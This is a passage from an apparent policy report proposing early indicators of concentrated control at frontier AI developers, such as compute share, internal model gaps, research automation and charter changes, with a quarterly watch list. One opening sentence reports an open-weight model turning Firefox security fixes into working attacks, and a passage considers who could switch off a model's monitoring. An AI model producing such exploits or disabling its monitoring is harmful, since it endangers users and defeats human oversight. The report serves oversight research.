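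Wide access has its own dangers. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once thousands of people have copies. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Z.ai's open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Grey and Segerie (2025) warn in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that AI could let one motivated person do what used to take a team of experts and a lot of money.

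A sensible response to concentration is therefore to give more people the power to say no, which doesn't require giving them the model. The replies are good reasons not to treat a high HHI as an emergency, but weaker reasons not to monitor concentration, because what makes it fairly harmless today, such as close rivals and staff who can refuse, could disappear.

### Eight candidate indicators

An early indicator is a measurable change that appears before control becomes concentrated, while people can still limit it. The warning times below are rough judgments, since nobody has measured them.

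| Indicator | Data source | Possible warning | How it could mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One developer's growing share of compute in use | Outside estimates, company accounts | Up to a year, minus the delay in publishing | The extra chips may only serve customers |
| Gap between internal and released models | Developers' own disclosures | Weeks to months | The developer chooses what to test |
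| Compute kept for internal research | Occasional disclosures | Months | The share can fall while the amount rises |
| Automation of AI research | Developers' reports, spending on coding agents | Months to years | Staff may overestimate the speed-up |
| New share classes or charter changes | State records, the press, prospectuses | Days to months | Nobody may ever use the new powers |
| Departures of people able to object | The press, company websites, job postings | Unknown | People leave for many other reasons |
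| Fewer people with authority over the best systems | Nothing public | Unknown | Tighter access can be good security |
| Reliance on one supplier | Prospectuses, quarterly reports | Up to 18 months | A supplier may be able to block but not to direct |

A growing share of compute can give early warning because a developer needs the chips before it can train a better model on them, but much of that warning is lost if the estimates arrive late. Epoch AI published its estimates of compute in use at the end of 2025 more than eight months later. Spending is a rougher measure but is available sooner. Epoch AI had a figure for Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 within seven weeks. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. If both rates continued, Anthropic's spending would grow by a third each year relative to OpenAI's. Neither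 measure would include chips that a developer used through a partner and left off its own books.

Compute for internal research is a better guide to a developer's next models than compute for customers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking how a developer divides its compute among activities. The amount matters as well as the share. OpenAI's compute for research and training probably more than doubled in 2025, even though its share of the company's total fell to about half. Half of the 1.74 million H100-equivalents OpenAI had at the end of 2025 is 870,000, and a year earlier it had only 386,000 in total.

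The gap between labs' internal and released models is the most direct sign of exclusive access, and one of the hardest to observe. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected labs to keep models capable of AI research in-house, and 20% expected a public release. One suggested a lab could keep its best model and sell cheaper ones trained to imitate it.

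Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, want developers to describe how their internal models differ from public ones in important fields. They also want developers to publish scores on a few standard tests after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Anthropic showed that such disclosure is possible when it reported a big jump in its Mythos model's cyber abilities before releasing the model.

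A developer could easily game a gap in scores by testing a weaker version or choosing a field in which the two models hardly differ. Models also score close to the maximum on several of the usual tests. The number of days between a model's first internal use and its release is harder to distort, but outsiders learn it only after the release, and there is no such number for a model that is never released. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) identifies a similar problem in the law, where a developer may be able to avoid the rules on deployment by calling a working internal system "research".

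Publishing the gap could also do harm. Charnock and colleagues accept that other developers might speed up if they learned that a rival was shifting towards internal use, and they suggest giving the sensitive details to regulators or auditors in confidence.

### Automation and the people who can object

Automating research affects who controls a lab because a lab that needs fewer researchers has fewer people who can object. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's research and development work by August 2026, meaning it did most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised and approved the result. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work.

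Measures of how much AI speeds up research vary widely. Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive on average, but in August the company did not yet believe that its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Both could be true, because faster coding doesn't help much if researchers then wait for experiments to finish. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, warns in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that such staff surveys are hard to calibrate. It also points out that research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automates it, so full automation would come too late to serve as an early sign.

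Records of what a lab spends are more objective. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently doubled about every month, which would be an eightfold rise in a quarter. But this doesn't measure how much the agents help. Chan and colleagues suggest also tracking the share of AI research spending that goes to compute. If a lab spends $8 billion on research compute and $2 billion on researchers, that share is 80%. If compute spending rose to $18 billion, the share would reach 90% even if the lab employed as many people as before, so it should be reported alongside headcount.

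The number of people with authority over the best systems would be more useful still. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report roughly how many employees can use internal models and how senior they are. A fall in the number with access could mean that a few executives were keeping the best model for themselves, or that the company was protecting it from theft. A clearer measure would be the smallest number of people who could, without anyone else's approval, start a training run, change whose orders a model follows or turn off its monitoring. A fall from five people to one would be a warning, however many employees could use the model.

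People also need to understand the work before they can object to it. Bodkin and colleagues propose audits in which staff explain a sample of AI-written research without AI's help. If they fail, work on that contribution would stop until they have fixed the problem. The failure rate could be another indicator, although Bodkin and colleagues know of no published oversight scheme for frontier developers that requires such a test.

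A departure should count as a warning sign only if the person could have blocked a decision. That includes directors, trustees, founders with votes, and heads of safety or security, but not a well-known researcher with no such role. Even then, a single resignation is weak evidence. Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of OpenAI's and Anthropic's job postings, which could help show whether a company was replacing safety staff who left or letting the team shrink. A company could disguise a departure by giving the person an advisory title, and a confidentiality agreement could hide the reason for it.

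Charter changes are harder to disguise because they take legal effect and leave a record, but they can go unnoticed until someone reads that record. xAI had stopped being a Nevada benefit corporation by May 2024, but CNBC didn't report this until August 2025.

Supply contracts can give early warning of concentration because developers often sign them a year or more before the chips arrive. Changing suppliers may not make a developer more independent if the new supplier uses the same chip design.

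### Signs that come too late

Profits are a late sign of concentration because a developer usually earns large profits only after it has built a successful model and sold it widely. They can also be misleading. For example, Anthropic had an accounting loss of about $80 billion while becoming more valuable.

Top income shares would show concentration even later. The 2026 dispute over the top 1%'s share was about estimates for 2019, before most of the current AI companies had significant revenue. Even an up-to-date series would leave out founders' gains on shares they haven't sold.

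Market value is a poor early sign of dangerous concentration, since it can double because of interest rates, excitement about AI or a good quarter without anyone gaining or losing control. Share prices change by the second, but a private developer's value stays fixed between funding rounds, sometimes for months.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest other measures for tracking gradual disempowerment, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI and the amount of money AI spends without supervision. They don't identify the tipping points beyond which people couldn't recover their influence.

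### What outsiders could have seen

| Event | First public sign | When it took effect | Warning | Who could have acted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| xAI merges with SpaceX | Nevada company records, 21 January 2026 | 2 February 2026 | 12 days | xAI's investors, mainly by suing |
| Anthropic creates the founder share | Press report, 18 August 2026 | About 19 November 2026 | Three months | Existing shareholders, possibly the trustees, new investors |
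| OpenAI's share of world compute rises | OpenAI's capacity figures, January 2026 | During 2025 | None | Nobody, except over later contracts |

Reuters reported on 29 January 2026 that SpaceX and xAI were in merger talks, and that two companies had been registered in Nevada for the deal on 21 January. The report gave most people four days' warning of the merger. Outsiders did not see SpaceX's estimate of Elon Musk's post-listing voting power until June.

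An alarm about the merger would have been partly false, because Musk already controlled both companies and the number of frontier developers stayed the same. But the merger left xAI without outside shareholders of its own, so fewer people could object to its decisions. Regulators had little chance to intervene, because American rules generally don't require advance notice of a merger between companies that the same person controls. The departures of xAI's co-founders couldn't have predicted the merger, since most of them came in the two months after it.

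Anthropic's reported plan to give its founders extra votes is a better example of early warning. When Anthropic announced its confidential draft prospectus in June, it hadn't set the number of shares or the price. The Information reported the plan for extra votes on 18 August. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* repeated the report but cautioned that the details were unknown and the plan could still change. Three days later, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a Bloomberg story with similar information from another anonymous source.

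Both stories put Dario Amodei's own stake at about 2%, so a search for large shareholders would have missed the plan. Anthropic made the exact figure of 50.1% public on 26 October, in its registration statement.

Several groups could have acted before the listing. Existing shareholders, whose approval Anthropic sought, could have refused or bargained. New investors could have declined to buy the shares or offered less for them. The trustees may have known before the press did. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that Anthropic's charter entitled them to advance notice of certain key board actions, although a later charter could have changed this. The SEC could require a clear description of the share but had no general power to forbid it.

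The compute test is less encouraging because the data arrived late. OpenAI's compute grew about 4.5-fold in 2025 while the world's total roughly tripled, so OpenAI's share rose from around 6% to around 9%. OpenAI published the capacity figures behind this estimate after the year had ended, and Epoch AI's comparison with other developers followed only in September. By then, anyone worried about the increase could have influenced only new contracts. The five hyperscalers' share of the compute owned has also risen since early 2024, but outsiders had no consistent data series for it until 2026.

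It isn't clear that anyone should have acted, because at the end of 2025 the five developers' shares were still fairly even and much of OpenAI's growth went to serving customers. The test shows the indicator can detect a change, but only after it has happened.

### Thresholds and false alarms

A new share class either exists or doesn't, so any new one is worth checking, but thresholds for compute share need to allow for estimation error. OpenAI used about 28% of the five developers' compute at the end of 2025, but the 90% range for its own chips would put that share anywhere from 22% to 33%, even if the other four estimates were exactly right. A rise from 28% to 32% could therefore be an error. Changes may be more reliable than levels if Epoch AI keeps the same method, because an error that affects both years in the same way partly cancels out.

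There is no agreed threshold for automation. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said what value of its published measures would make it slow down. They cite a survey in which one researcher worried that making a red line more concrete also makes it less relevant to the underlying risk. A public threshold also gives a company a reason to stay just below it, for example by having a person formally approve work that AI led.

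Rare dangers produce many false alarms, even with good indicators. Suppose control becomes dangerously concentrated in 2% of quarters, and an indicator catches 80% of those cases but also goes off in 5% of ordinary quarters. The chance that an alarm is real is:

(0.02 × 0.80) ÷ (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05) = about 25%

If the indicators were independent, requiring two to go off together would raise the chance that an alarm is real to about 84%, but it would catch only 64% of real cases instead of 80%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the indicators are related. A developer that buys many more chips will often do more internal research and automate more of it, so one cause could set off three alarms.

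A longer list of indicators also produces more false alarms. If eight independent indicators each gave a false alarm in 5% of quarters, there would be at least one false alarm in about a third of quarters and in about four out of five years. The 5% rate is invented for this example, since nobody knows the real rates.

The response to a warning sign should match the strength of the evidence. A single alarm should lead to a few days of checking, which takes so little effort that many false alarms are acceptable at that stage. A public accusation or a regulator's intervention should require a second source and an explanation of what the people in control could now do that they couldn't do before.

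### A quarterly watch list

To validate an early indicator, researchers would have to show that it changed before known cases of dangerous concentration and not at other times. They have no agreed set of such cases at frontier developers, so none of these indicators has been validated as a predictor of danger. Some have passed easier tests, such as signaling a change in voting rights. The thresholds below are proposals, and the last column shows how far each indicator has been tested.

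| What to check | When to investigate | Source | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charters, share classes and rights to appoint directors | Any change | State records, SEC filings, the press | Not validated; gave three months' notice of the founder share |
| Each developer's share of the five-developer compute total | A rise of 10 points in a year, or any share above 40% | Epoch AI | Not validated; too slow in the 2025 test |
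| Compute spending | One developer growing twice as fast as its rivals for two quarters | Quarterly reports, Epoch AI | Not validated; measured but untested |
| Compute at risk if the largest supplier leaves | More than three months of the developer's whole supply | Prospectuses, contracts | Not validated; measured for Anthropic only |
| Share of research that AI leads | Above 50% | Developers' reports | Only proposed; Anthropic has published a first figure |
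| Departures of directors, trustees and heads of safety or security | Two in a quarter at one developer | The press, company websites | Only proposed |
| Gap between internal and released models | A clearly stronger model in internal use for over six months | Developers' reports, regulators | Only proposed |
| Compute kept for internal research | The amount doubles in six months | Confidential reports | Only proposed |
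| Smallest group that can direct the best model without approval | Fewer than three people | Confidential reports, audits | Only proposed |

Anthropic would already trigger the supplier alarm, because it could lose three to five months of compute if SpaceX stopped supplying it. This dependence is a reason to read the contracts' exit terms each quarter, especially since either side will soon be able to give notice, but it isn't evidence that SpaceX directs what Anthropic does.

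The best time to compile the list is about seven weeks after each quarter ends, when American companies have published their results and large fund managers have reported their holdings. For the last quarter of 2026, that means mid-February 2027. Charter changes and press reports need checking between editions, since the xAI merger went from first rumour to completion in less than a week.

Each edition should date every figure and leave a blank where no figure is available. If a developer stops publishing a number it used to release, the compilers should also ask why. They should record every alarm, what they found when they checked it, and any important change they missed. After a few years, those records would provide the first real estimates of how often each indicator is wrong.
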